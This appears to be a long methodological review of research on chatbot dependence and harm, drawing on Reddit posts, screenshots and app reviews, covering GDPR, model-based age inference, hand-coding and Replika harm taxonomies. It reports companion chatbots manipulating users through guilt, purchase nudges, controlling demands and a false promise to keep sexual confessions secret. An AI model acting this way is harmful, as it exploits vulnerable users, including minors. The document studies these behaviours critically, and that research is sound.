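The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds European universities wherever the people posting live. It covers even public information if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person it describes, given the cost and time required. Information about health and sex life gets extra protection, with exceptions for research with safeguards and for information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It is debatable whether a 15-year-old with a throwaway account has done that, and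 under the regulation children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks.

US and European rules apply different tests. An American review board can ask whether a post was private, and the answer doesn't depend on how easily the poster can be identified. Under the GDPR, a collection of pseudonymous posts is harder to treat as anonymous when it is easier to identify who wrote them. Identifying people from their posts has become much easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) found that language models can match pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale for a few dollars each, although the accounts tested were probably easier to identify than most.

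### Guessing an author's age

Both Drexel studies used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to guess ages, but with different instructions. For the r/CharacterAI study, the prompt required very high certainty. The model had to list clues such as a stated age or a mention of school, rate each from 1 to 5, and count only those rated 4 or 5. Slang and a dramatic tone did not count. The model selected 497 of 5,535 posts, or 9%.

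To check it, the first author labelled 100 random posts and compared the labels with the model's, which gave a kappa of 0.74. That score depends on very few cases, because a model that selects 9% of posts will select only about nine in a random hundred. If the author and the model each picked nine posts and agreed on seven of them, kappa would be 0.76. If the author then changed one of those seven labels, it would fall to 0.68. Only one person labelled the posts, so nobody knows how often two people would agree about which posts a teenager wrote.

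The 260-subreddit study used a looser prompt, with instructions to take a "balanced but cautious approach". A post with no stated age could qualify on three moderate clues, such as mentions of exams, classmates and trouble with friends. The model selected 6,511 of 9,884 posts, or 66%.

Part of the jump from 9% to 66% may be real. The keyword search for the later study included phrases such as "skipped school" and "affecting grades" and a whole group of youth slang, so it probably brought in more teenagers. The published accuracy figures do not settle the matter, as one can see by working backwards from them. On 1,000 test posts, Namvarpour and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.908 along with the precision of 0.954 and recall of 0.740. Only one set of counts fits those numbers, give or take a post or two:

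| | Labelled teen | Labelled not teen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects the post | 230 | 11 | 241 |
| Model does not select it | 81 | 678 | 759 |
| Total | 311 | 689 | 1,000 |

These counts also reproduce the reported kappa of 0.771. The model selected about 24% of the test posts but 66% of the posts in the study, so either the two sets were very different or the model behaved very differently on them.

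If the model made errors at the same rates on this collection as in the test, teenagers must have written about 89% of the 9,884 posts. That is possible, but high for a collection that includes general forums about ChatGPT. If teenagers instead wrote 31% of the posts, as in the test, there were only about 3,070 teenage posts, and more than half of the 6,511 that the model selected were wrong. The model's precision in actual use could therefore be anywhere from under 0.5 to almost 1.

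The paper does not explain how the team chose the 1,000 test posts, either in its account of the screening or in its appendix on the prompt. If they came from the 9,884, the gap is very hard to explain. A broader collection would account for the gap, but then the scores would not measure how well the model worked on the 9,884 posts that mattered. Labelling a few hundred random posts from the 9,884 would resolve this in a few days.

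According to the same table, a team that used the model to exclude teenagers would drop the 241 selected posts and keep 759, of which 81 (11%) would still carry the teen label.

Inferring someone's age is itself an ethical problem. *Understanding who uses Reddit* treats assigning traits such as age, gender and diagnosis as a concern separate from consent and anonymity. A wrong guess can put an adult's sexual post into a collection of posts by minors. Even a correct guess can expose something a teenager was hiding, and some of the 260 subreddits are for adults only. The label also stays in the researchers' files, where it could later help someone looking for vulnerable children.

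Berkane and colleagues took posts from r/teenagers and r/TeenagersButBetter and labelled the communities rather than individual authors. The labels are rough because adults can also post in these communities, and the sample misses teenagers who write only on r/CharacterAI. But community labels are accurate enough for comparing what teenagers and parents talk about, and they don't create a list of probable minors.

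### When a post suggests immediate danger

A researcher may find a post by someone who appears to be planning suicide. US law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, though some states require any adult who suspects child abuse to report it, and clinicians may also have professional duties. Whether the researcher has a moral duty to help depends mostly on how old the post is.

When coders read the early posts in the r/CharacterAI collection, any emergency described in them had been over for two years. Messaging the poster then would help nobody and would reveal that a stranger had been reading their posts. But a team that collects posts as they appear may see a suicidal post within minutes. It may also have a model that detects such posts, which could alert it to an emergency that no other reader has noticed.

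Those who oppose contacting users who seem to be in danger argue that the alarm may be false and that other users usually reply first. They also note that contacting a user counts as an interaction, which may turn the study into human-subjects research and require protections for minors that it did not need before. This is a poor reason to ignore a child in danger, and a team can prepare for the change by agreeing on a procedure with the ethics board in advance.

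Any Reddit user can report a post out of concern for its author, and Reddit then sends the author information about crisis services. This lets researchers offer modest help without identifying or writing to anyone. A team that collects posts live should at least report worrying posts this way, and should decide before it starts who checks the posts that the model flags, how quickly, and what would justify calling the police. A team that downloads images also needs a plan for illegal sexual images of minors, which it is not allowed to keep as research data.

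The ethics sections of the two Drexel papers do not describe a procedure for emergencies, although Namvarpour and colleagues say that the posts they studied include disclosures about self-harm and suicide. Such a procedure may have made little difference, since both studies used archived posts.

### Quotations, outside services and shared data

Once a team has the posts, it can protect their authors in several ways, and recent studies combine them differently.

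| Study | Published examples | Subreddit names | Language model | Data shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues | Paraphrased | Named | OpenAI | No usernames or post identifiers |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Paraphrased | Left out of the results, listed in the appendix | OpenAI | Counts for each subreddit |
| Rowe and colleagues | Paraphrased | 1,000 subreddits, pooled | Google, with no training on the posts | Summaries of 575,000 posts |
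| *r/ADHD* | Paraphrased, then checked with search engines | Named | OpenAI, with no training on the posts by default | None |

Quoting a post verbatim is the easiest way to expose its author, since anyone can paste the quotation into a search engine. Paraphrasing helps less than researchers tend to assume. Reagle tested it in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (2022) by trying to find the original posts behind 22 published reports. He found a source for all three reports that quoted verbatim and for 11 of the 19 that reworded their quotations.

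The *r/ADHD* researchers searched for each of their paraphrases and confirmed that the original post did not come up. They also checked that each original was still public, to avoid using words its author had since withdrawn. These checks take little effort and every team should do them, although failing to find the original is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because language models can match posts by meaning even when they share no phrases. He et al. reworded posts and also blurred or removed details, and Zhang et al. changed or removed names, ages and locations.

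Neither Drexel paper reports a search test. The current version of the r/CharacterAI paper states that all excerpts are paraphrased, but they are easy to mistake for exact quotes because the paper puts them in quotation marks and introduces them as what teenagers said. The 2025 version prints many of the same sentences, also in quotation marks. Some contain slang and grammatical slips, which suggests that the researchers either reworded the posts lightly or imitated the teenagers' style. Repeating these lines as a child's exact words is a mistake, and if the rewording was light, it also makes the child easier to find.

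Paraphrasing can weaken the evidence. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* includes a few verbatim excerpts, chosen because they contain no personal information, since exact wording can change what a language model predicts. In research on harm, exact wording matters most when a post includes the chatbot's reply, since a paraphrase of a threat is weak evidence that the system made one. But people can find a post by searching for the chatbot's quoted reply just as easily as by searching for the user's own words. A reasonable compromise is to publish only paraphrases and let a second team inspect the originals under a confidentiality agreement. Namvarpour and colleagues could support such an inspection because they analysed only quotations that matched the original text exactly and kept an internal record of where each came from.

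Hiding the names of subreddits protects people only if the rest of the paper does not reveal those names. Namvarpour and colleagues omit the names from their results but label each example with the chatbot involved, and a table in the appendix shows that r/CharacterAI supplied 2,254 of the 3,930 posts. The same table lists 20 subreddits that contributed one post each. In a small community, that comes close to identifying a single person whom a model classified as a minor. Statistical agencies routinely merge or suppress such small counts, and the team could have done the same without losing anything of value from the table.

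Sending posts to an outside model gives another organization a copy. The *r/ADHD* team and Rowe and colleagues both address whether the provider could train on the posts, but even a provider that agrees not to do so keeps the text on its servers for some time. In the 260-subreddit study, the provider was OpenAI and some of the posts were about ChatGPT, so the company processed accounts of harm from its own product, possibly written by minors. Running a downloadable model on the university's own computers avoids this. It takes more work, but deciding whether a post mentions an exam does not require the best model available.

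Sharing data lets other researchers check the work, but it can also expose the people who wrote the posts. Berkane and colleagues released the identifiers of their posts without the text or the labels. This respects deletions, but until the poster deletes a post, anyone can use its identifier to find their account, and most of the posts come from forums for teenagers. Rowe and colleagues' summaries contain no searchable wording. But a model wrote all 575,000 of them, too many for anyone to read, and a classmate may still recognise the poster from an accurate summary of an unusual event. For posts by minors, it is safer to publish the code and the counts, and to give the identifiers only to researchers who apply for them and whose own ethics board has agreed.

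## Coding posts by hand to study dependence on chatbots

Much of the most detailed evidence on emotional dependence comes from researchers who read a few hundred posts and coded them by hand. A careful reader can tell a joke from a plea for help more reliably than a keyword search can. But a coder who expects to find addiction may see it in posts by people who just like an app.

### From first reading to codebook

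Coders often begin without a list of labels. They read a few dozen posts and give each passage a short description, called an open code. A passage about staying home from a party because the chatbot would be lonely might get the codes "turning down an invitation" and "worrying about the chatbot's feelings". As descriptions recur, the coders merge them into fewer, broader codes. The codebook defines each one, ideally with an example and a rule for borderline cases.

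Two or more coders then label the same posts separately and compare the results. Disagreements often come from a vague definition, so the coders rewrite it and try again on new posts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this process in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, using 794 posts and comments found by searching for talk of chatbot addiction. Three coders worked through 50 entries together, then labelled another 85 separately. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among three or more coders, was 0.69. Most disagreements concerned entries that discussed chatbot addiction in general without saying that the writer had experienced it. The team decided to count only self-reports, and kappa rose to 0.78 on another 78 entries. The coders then divided the remaining 581 among themselves.

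A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but the rule can still be wrong. For example, three coders may all count "I'm addicted lol" as a symptom of dependence when the poster was joking.

Many teams report no agreement figure for their themes. Laestadius and colleagues discussed posts until they reached consensus. In the r/CharacterAI study, a single researcher applied the codes and reviewed them with the team; the study's kappa of 0.74 is for coding the posters' ages, not their dependence. Discussion catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how often another coder would have chosen differently. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) is even harder to check. It groups 41 initial codes into themes with no agreement figure, and it keeps 5,370 of roughly 5,800 posts as relevant, even though six of its 11 subreddits are general forums on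 religion, spirituality or mental health, where most posts presumably have nothing to do with chatbots.

Coders stop adding codes when new posts no longer give them new ideas, which is called saturation. Shen and colleagues required 25 consecutive entries with no new theme, and reached that point by the end of the second sample. This method works well for common experiences but badly for rare ones. If one entry in 200 described a particular harm, there was about an even chance that none of the first 135 entries mentioned it. The most serious harms are probably among the rare ones, so their absence from a finished codebook is weak evidence that they do not happen.

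### Building categories from the posts

Grounded theory is a method for developing an explanation from the material instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Coders compare each new post with earlier ones and write notes on how the codes might connect. Laestadius and colleagues applied grounded theory to posts on r/replika, starting from a broad question about how the Replika chatbot helps or fails people who struggle with their mental health.

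They searched for terms about mental illness, loneliness, suicide and self-injury and found 742 posts. After removing duplicates, empty posts and 154 posts unrelated to mental health, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, dated June 2017 to April 2021. Two researchers open-coded 90 posts. One of them then coded the whole collection, and before each weekly meeting two team members independently coded 20 posts to compare. The final codebook had more than 70 codes, most of them phrased as actions, such as "Missing Replika".

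From the coded posts, the team identified emotional dependence, a term from research on couples that they use for an excessive attachment someone wants to continue even though it is making them unhappy. In their account, it develops when a user needs support, Replika provides some, and Replika also presents itself as having feelings and needs. Dependent users were hurt by careless replies during a crisis, by Replika's demands for attention, and by the company's changes to the product. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when, according to users, Luka moved many free features into a paid subscription. Some who could not afford it wrote about self-harm and suicide.

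The most original finding is what Laestadius and colleagues call role-taking, in which users consider the relationship from the chatbot's side. Replika often told people that it had missed them or felt lonely while they were away. One user, who worried about being addicted, felt guilty for not talking to it enough and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another felt extreme guilt for having "raised" a depressed Replika, but could not delete it because it was a best friend. A third told Replika that it would be deleted, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the subreddit how to cope with the guilt. Many of these users felt this way even though they knew that Replika was software.

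Older measures of technology dependence don't cover this. People may feel guilty about the hours they spend on Instagram, but not towards the app itself. If role-taking keeps people attached, then advice for heavy social media users, such as setting a time limit, may not address the problem. Laestadius and colleagues suggest drawing instead on how therapists help people leave bad relationships.

The study is weaker on how dependence begins. Lonely users generally said that they had been lonely before they found Replika, but most posts describe a single point in time, and the team says it could not reconstruct from them how dependence developed. The team also found harmful experiences in 218 posts and good ones in 144. This ratio is weak evidence about Replika users in general, because the team searched for terms such as "depressed" and "suicidal".

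### Applying an existing framework

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied 318 r/CharacterAI posts. They built categories from the posts to learn why teenagers start and stop using the service, but used an existing list to identify dependence. The list comes from Griffiths (2005), who argues in *The Biopsychosocial Approach to Addiction* that all addictions, including those that involve no drug, share six components: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. The Nokia team later had a language model apply the same six components.

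A framework makes studies easier to compare and saves coders from inventing categories that already exist. But it also tells them what to look for. Consider this invented post:

> ok I'm officially addicted to this app lol. Up till 3 again finishing my vampire story. It used to be 20 minutes before bed. I deleted it for exams and was miserable, then reinstalled it the day they ended. Mum says I never come downstairs any more. It's the only thing getting me through this year.

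| Component | Evidence in the post | What the coder must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates thoughts and behaviour | Up until 3 again | Whether the story fills the writer's days or only some evenings |
| Mood modification: the activity changes how the person feels | "Getting me through this year" | Whether the app relieves real distress or is just something to look forward to |
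| Tolerance: the person needs more for the same effect | 20 minutes became hours | Whether 20 minutes stopped being satisfying or the story got longer |
| Withdrawal: the person feels bad without the activity | Miserable after deleting it | Whether the missing app or the exams caused the misery |
| Conflict: the activity interferes with the rest of life | Late nights and a complaining mother | Whether sleep, school or family life suffered |
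| Relapse: the person tries to cut down and fails | Reinstalled it | Whether this was a failed attempt to quit or a planned break that ended on time |

A lenient coder could record all six components, while a strict coder could record none. The writer may be a teenager who is giving up other parts of life, or one who has taken up vampire fiction and enjoys it. A further sentence such as "I've stopped seeing my friends and this is the fourth time I've tried to quit" would be enough to code conflict and relapse, but the coder cannot ask the writer for more information.

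### What the counts contain

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues counted posts for each code rather than for each component, and most components have several codes. Because a post can have more than one code, the number of posts that show a component is between the count for its most common code and the sum of the counts for all its codes. The last column gives Shen and colleagues' counts for the 197 entries in which they found at least one symptom.

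| Component | Largest code in the 318 r/CharacterAI posts | Possible range of posts | Entries across 14 subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustrated about their own use, 60 | 60–171 | 63 |
| Salience | Feeling attached to bots, 43 | 43–144 | 109 |
| Withdrawal | Upset or frustrated with updates, 22 | 22–33 | 38 |
| Tolerance | Started out innocent, 13 | 13–18 | Not reported |
| Relapse | Describing a relapse, 15 | 15 | 45 |
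| Mood modification | Improves mood, 13 | 13 | 28 |

The codes are often looser than the components they stand for. Two thirds or more of the posts coded as withdrawal are complaints about updates, and even someone who opens an app once a week can be furious about a change to it. Only five posts describe thinking about Character.AI after quitting. Only five report growing use, which comes closest to tolerance but does not by itself show that the old amount was no longer enough.

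The totals also depend on where a code sits in the codebook. The team found 13 posts in which Character.AI improved the writer's mood, and 39 in which teenagers used it to cope with stress or distress, which were coded as reasons for starting. The two definitions are nearly the same. Lost friendships count as salience here, although they look more like conflict by Griffiths' definition. The table is therefore not reliable evidence that conflict matters most to teenagers and salience to users in general.

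Coding posts with the addiction model can also miss details that researchers using grounded theory would notice. One teenager had deleted the app but still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for abandoning them. In their r/CharacterAI study, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues treat this as withdrawal, whereas Laestadius and colleagues would probably have called it role-taking. Both labels fit, but only role-taking captures the teenager's sense of responsibility for the characters. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues acknowledge that the addiction model may have oversimplified the emotions in the posts.

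### Starting, stopping and losing access

Most of the 318 r/CharacterAI posts do not explain why the writer began using chatbots. At most 94 have a code for a reason. Coping with distress was the most common reason (39 posts), followed by loneliness (24) and support for mental health problems (13). Only ten posts mention creative writing, and only eight mention boredom. Some teenagers had made characters to stand in for an absent or hostile parent.

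Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues conclude that teenagers who came to rely too heavily on the service had more often started for emotional reasons than for fun. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group. Teenagers who started for emotional reasons and never had a problem would rarely appear in a search for words like "addict" and "craving".

Of the posts about stopping, 40 describe gradually realising that the habit was harmful. Another 36 ask for advice on how to quit, so many of those writers had presumably not quit. In 18 posts, the writers used the chatbot less after finding friends, a partner or other priorities offline, sometimes without deciding to stop. A further 17 say that new content filters had made the chatbot dull or irritating.

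The later study by Namvarpour and colleagues gives a fuller picture because it did not sort posts into components of addiction. A program grouped 17,053 quotations by similarity, and two authors read through the groups together, discarding or merging some and naming the 53 that remained. More than a third of the quotations fitted no group. The authors arranged the 53 groups under seven themes, and a post can fall under more than one. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers the moral, social and academic harms of dependence. The next, with 1,553, covers chatbots as an always-available source of comfort.

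The first of those totals includes posts about using AI for schoolwork and getting around AI detectors, so a post from a student who wants help disguising an AI-written essay can count towards the harms of dependence even if the student isn't attached to a chatbot.

Users reported specific benefits. One tried out new pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Others described panic or painful memories through a fictional scene because saying it directly was too hard. Some harms came from the same qualities that made the chatbots helpful. A chatbot that acted hurt when its user left made one person feel guilty about pursuing someone at school. Another user did well in several difficult classes but did not enjoy it because they spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot.

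Losing access was itself a harm. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and another said an update had left a character dead. A minor shut out by age restrictions had been using the app to manage their mental health. Several users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to bans that also removed comfort and creative play. In the r/CharacterAI study, new restrictions upset some teenagers and helped others to leave.

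Researchers should be careful about reading distress over losing access to a chatbot as proof of dependence, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. To show that the attachment was harmful, a post has to describe how it affected the writer's life before access ended.

### Whether the posts show addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They argue that new technologies regularly cause moral panics and that researchers have a record of turning everyday habits into disorders. They count at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use. Before calling any behaviour addictive, they want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning that the person can no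 longer manage ordinary life. They find that research on chatbots does not provide this evidence, and worry that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

The six components alone cannot answer this objection. Even if all addictions share them, something with a few of them may not be an addiction. A new romance also brings constant thoughts, better moods and misery during separation. The word "addicted" in a post is also poor evidence. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports on an experiment with 824 adult Instagram users. When researchers hinted that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants readily accepted the idea, and many called themselves addicted without having any real symptoms. The label probably spreads in much the same way on a forum where members joke every day about being addicted.

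The best reply is that dependence should be judged by impairment rather than time spent, and that some posts report impairment. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues mostly avoid the word "addiction" and note that heavy use is harmful only if it causes distress or impairment, but some teenagers in their collection skipped classes, meals and sleep to keep talking. Shen and colleagues defend the label more firmly, arguing that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. They point to gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises. Its definition requires impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, typically for 12 months, but it sets no number of hours. By that standard, missing class every day for a half-hour chat may be more of a problem than spending all Saturday writing stories with a chatbot.

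The published counts shrink when we apply this criterion. Three of the r/CharacterAI codes describe damage to other parts of the user's life: neglecting everything else (40 posts), losing relationships (24) and giving up hobbies (16). Depending on how much these codes overlap, they cover 40 to 80 posts, or 13% to 25% of the collection. Shen and colleagues found conflict in 63 of their 334 relevant entries, or 19%, and no symptom in 137. So only about a fifth of posts selected for discussing addiction clearly describe impairment, though some of the other writers may have been badly affected and not mentioned it.

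Dozens of people independently describe losing sleep, friends or schoolwork to a chatbot and failing to stop. It is very unlikely that they all made it up, so heavy chatbot use is not always just enthusiasm. Hand coding is also good at showing how users explain their trouble, such as by loneliness or guilt towards a character. It cannot show that these people would meet a clinical definition, since few posts cover 12 months and nobody examined the writers. It also cannot show how common the problem is among users. Namvarpour and colleagues say that their topics are neither a prevalence estimate nor a clinical assessment.

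Future codebooks could avoid much of the dispute by recording the details critics ask for: whether a writer reports failed attempts to cut down, distress, or specific damage such as missed classes or lost sleep. Coders would record each item separately and could answer "unclear". Readers who reject the word "addiction" could still use those counts, and researchers with access to donated chat logs could check some of them against the conversations.

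## Using shared conversations and app reviews to study manipulation and harassment

People who depend on a chatbot often know it, so their own accounts are good evidence of dependence. Users' accounts are weaker evidence of manipulation, which means steering a user through guilt, deception or pressure rather than reasons, because it works best on people who don't notice it. For example, someone who buys a subscription because the chatbot seemed sad may remember the purchase as a kindness and never complain.

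Zhang and colleagues give a reworded example in which a Replika user has changed the chatbot's outfit but lacks the coins for a necklace. Replika asks for one anyway, and the user promises to try to make it work. Nothing in the user's words suggests a problem, so a search for posts that mention manipulation would miss this exchange. A coder can spot the problem only by reading the chatbot's side of the conversation.

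Sexual harassment depends on whether an advance was unwelcome. Replika sold erotic role-play as a paid feature, so one user might have paid for the same message that another had just refused. Researchers therefore need both the chatbot's words and the user's reaction. A shared conversation can show both, while an app review usually gives only the reaction. However, app reviews may come from people who would never join a forum.

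### Turning screenshots into data

Zhang and colleagues downloaded everything public on r/replika from 14 March 2017 to 14 March 2023. The posts contained 40,243 images, most of them screenshots of chats. A text-recognition program extracted the words, and the team assigned each block of text to a speaker by its position on the screen, with Replika on the left and the user on the right. They discarded 4,853 images without usable text, which left 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

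The subtraction shows that each remaining image became one excerpt, so someone who posted a long argument as four screenshots probably counts four times. Images with text that isn't a chat, such as memes or company notices, could also have been included, and the program would attribute their left-hand text to Replika. The team removed user levels and mobile carrier names as noise. The levels would have been worth keeping because they rise with use, so they would have shown whether a bad exchange happened to a new user or a long-time one.

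Two coders started with a codebook based on earlier lists of AI harms, such as financial loss. It fitted badly because those lists describe outcomes, and a screenshot rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. The coders rewrote the codebook around the chatbot's behaviour and borrowed categories such as manipulation and infidelity from research on human relationships. The new codebook had 13 behaviours in six categories. The coders labelled 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behaviour in 454. GPT-4o then labelled the rest, with some errors.

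| Category | Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| | Antisocial behaviour | 1,036 | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| | Physical aggression | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| | Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| | Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
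| | Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Misinformation | Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| | Biased opinion | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse | 468 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| | Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Privacy violations | Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The paper gives the counts and the shares of harmful excerpts; the last column is each count divided by 35,390. Sexual misconduct appears in 16.3% of the excerpts that Zhang and colleagues labelled harmful, and in 4.7% of all excerpts. Neither figure is the share of all Replika conversations that involve sexual misconduct, because nobody knows how often it appears in conversations that users did not post.

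The text of the paper gives a total of 10,371 harmful excerpts and its table gives 10,314, but the difference is too small to matter. The counts in the table add up exactly to its stated total, which means that each excerpt has only one label. If Replika flirts with a user to sell a subscription, the excerpt has to count as either sexual misconduct or manipulation, so manipulation may be more common than the table suggests.

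The figure also depends on the definition of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues use the word for subtle influence, such as emotional blackmail, deception and nudges to buy things. They classify open pressure as control, as when Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. If open pressure counts as manipulation, the two categories together contain 1,004 excerpts, or 2.8% of the collection.

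### Complaints, jokes and dares

Zhang and colleagues call harm actual when the user reports it or reacts to Replika with an emotion such as sadness, anger or fear. They call it potential when the user reports no harm but Replika's behaviour could plausibly cause some. A study limited to actual harm would leave out the request for a necklace and most successful manipulation.

Counting potential harm means relying on the coder's judgement instead of the user's. In one excerpt illustrating the substance abuse category, Replika proposes a date with spaghetti and cannabis, and the user happily accepts. The published proportions combine actual and potential harm, so they count users who begged Replika to stop together with users who were enjoying a story. Separate counts would have helped, although Zhang and colleagues note that many posts do not show how the user felt.

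Some users deliberately provoked Replika. In a popular challenge on r/replika, people gave the chatbot imaginary guns or knives to see what it would do, and some reported that it pretended to kill animals or people. These excerpts show that Replika would play along with violence, but they are weak evidence that users would encounter violence without asking for it.

To separate such cases, Zhang and colleagues describe four roles that the chatbot can play:

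| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages it or fails to object |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator: insults a user without provocation | Instigator: brings up smoking and calls it cool |
| User starts it | Facilitator: offers to help a user drink heavily | Enabler: responds eagerly to a user who talks of suicide |

The paper proposes these roles as a guide to responsibility. Under this proposal, a company should answer for abuse that its chatbot starts, and for missing safeguards when the user starts it. The idea is sensible, but a cropped screenshot often doesn't show who started an exchange. The paper gives no counts for the roles, so we can't tell how many of the harmful excerpts began with the user.

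### Whether a screenshot is genuine

Zhang and colleagues call the screenshots a direct and authentic record, but they describe no check for edited or staged images. Anyone can change the words on a web page with tools built into the browser and then take a screenshot. Some companion apps, including Character.AI, also let users rewrite the chatbot's replies. A screenshot of a rewritten reply accurately shows what was on the screen, but the model didn't produce those words.

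Staging is harder to detect because the chatbot did produce the reply. A user can tell the chatbot to act jealous, wait for a striking reply and crop out the instruction. The user can also regenerate a reply until a shocking one appears and post only that version.

Most people on r/replika had little to gain from a hoax, and a few hoaxes would barely change a count of 1,678 excerpts. Hoaxes matter more for rare and extreme behaviour, such as endorsing terrorism or urging suicide, where a handful of fakes could make up a large part of the evidence. Shocking images also attract more upvotes, which gives people more reason to fake them. A team with limited time should therefore check its rarest and worst examples first.

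A share link is stronger evidence than a screenshot. ChatGPT and some other assistants let a user publish a conversation as a page on the company's own site. The user cannot edit the replies on that page, and readers can see the earlier turns. But the conversation could still be staged, because saved instructions or memories from other chats may have shaped the replies without appearing on the page. Users can delete the link, so a researcher should save a dated copy. A shared conversation may also reveal more about the user than the user intended.

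The r/replika images came with no such links. A researcher in contact with a user could ask for a screen recording that scrolls back through the conversation, or for a copy of the user's data, which people in the European Union have a legal right to request from the company. For old screenshots from strangers, the best check is whether other users reported the same thing. If dozens of unconnected users post the same odd behaviour within a few weeks, before it is widely discussed, they probably did not all invent it. Later reports are less convincing because people may be copying earlier posts.

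### Posts read with their comments

In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues studied the same subreddit with a slower method, coding posts by hand. In May 2024 they collected 1,993 posts, about half new posts from 2024 and half top posts from 2023. They coded 111 of these, along with 4,401 comments, for what users told Replika and how it hurt them. Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.719 on two posts and 0.805 on two more after they revised the codebook. Four posts are a small sample for judging agreement, even with about 40 comments each.

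The most telling example of possible manipulation comes from a user who had become wary of discussing intimate topics. The user mentioned in passing that Replika sometimes switches into erotic role-play and then promises not to disclose anything to Luka. Replika cannot keep that promise, because Luka runs the service. A false assurance of secrecy that encourages sexual confessions is manipulation by deception, whether or not anyone at Luka designed it. The user did not call it manipulation, and without a screenshot we have only their recollection of what Replika said.

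In the comments, users advised each other to respond to hostile replies by typing STOP, voting the reply down, or choosing softer words, such as "touch" instead of "grab", because the chatbot might treat grabbing as violence. In effect, users had taken on the job of keeping the product safe. Their advice also makes the screenshots harder to interpret, because it shows that experienced users knew how to steer the chatbot towards the replies they wanted.

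Other users were angry with the company, Luka. One objected that it lured people into a romance with blurred messages behind a paywall, then filtered out anything beyond kissing and hugging. Such complaints are probably overrepresented, because half the collection consists of the most popular posts from 2023, the year Luka restricted erotic role-play. A sample of 111 posts also cannot show how common any of these experiences were, and Henriksen and colleagues do not give figures for this.

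### What app stores record

Three recent studies used app reviews to study users' experiences. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined complaints about Replika on Google Play. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2026) analysed 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) compared 17,012 reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

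Google Play supplies each review's text, star rating, and date, often the app version, and any developer reply. Apple offers a public feed of recent reviews, but Hossain and colleagues could get usable data from it for only three of their six apps.

The order in which a store returns reviews affects the sample. If reviews are sorted by relevance, the store's ranking determines which ones are collected. Taking the newest reviews up to a limit overrepresents recent events. Hossain and colleagues collected up to 8,000 Google Play reviews per app, apparently the most recent. Their ChatGPT reviews all date from May 2026, while those for DeepSeek go back to September 2025. One bad week in May could therefore have lowered ChatGPT's score much more than DeepSeek's.

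Developers also influence what people write. An app can ask for a rating at a moment its developer chooses, usually when things are going well, and this produces a lot of brief praise. Some reviews are fake. A study that keeps only negative reviews filters out paid praise, but not a competitor's invented complaint. Praise still distorts percentages, since every extra five-star review makes complaints look rarer. None of the three teams describes a step for detecting fake reviews. Hossain and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which would catch only fakes that repeat the same text.

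Star ratings are a poor guide to some harms. AlMulla and colleagues found that 95% of reviews about emotional connection with a chatbot were positive. People who cannot stop using an app, or who have been successfully manipulated by it, may well give it five stars. Starting from negative reviews works for studying harassment, because people resent it, but would discard much of the evidence on dependence.

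Developers' replies could confirm some complaints, since a developer who announces a fix admits that there was a fault, but such replies are rare. AlMulla and colleagues coded 96 replies and found that 31% mainly thanked the reviewer, 30% asked for more information and 2% reported a fix. Developers answered only 2% of reviews about emotional connection, compared with 12% of all reviews about AI features.

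### Harassment complaints about Replika

Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed 51,730 that were very short or very long, and a sentiment program then identified 35,105 of the rest as negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240, which left 800.

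The researchers excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, roughly 50 words, to save money on the model. This was unfortunate because long reviews are most likely to explain what happened and in what order. Of the 800 complaints they kept, 317 were too vague to show the circumstances.

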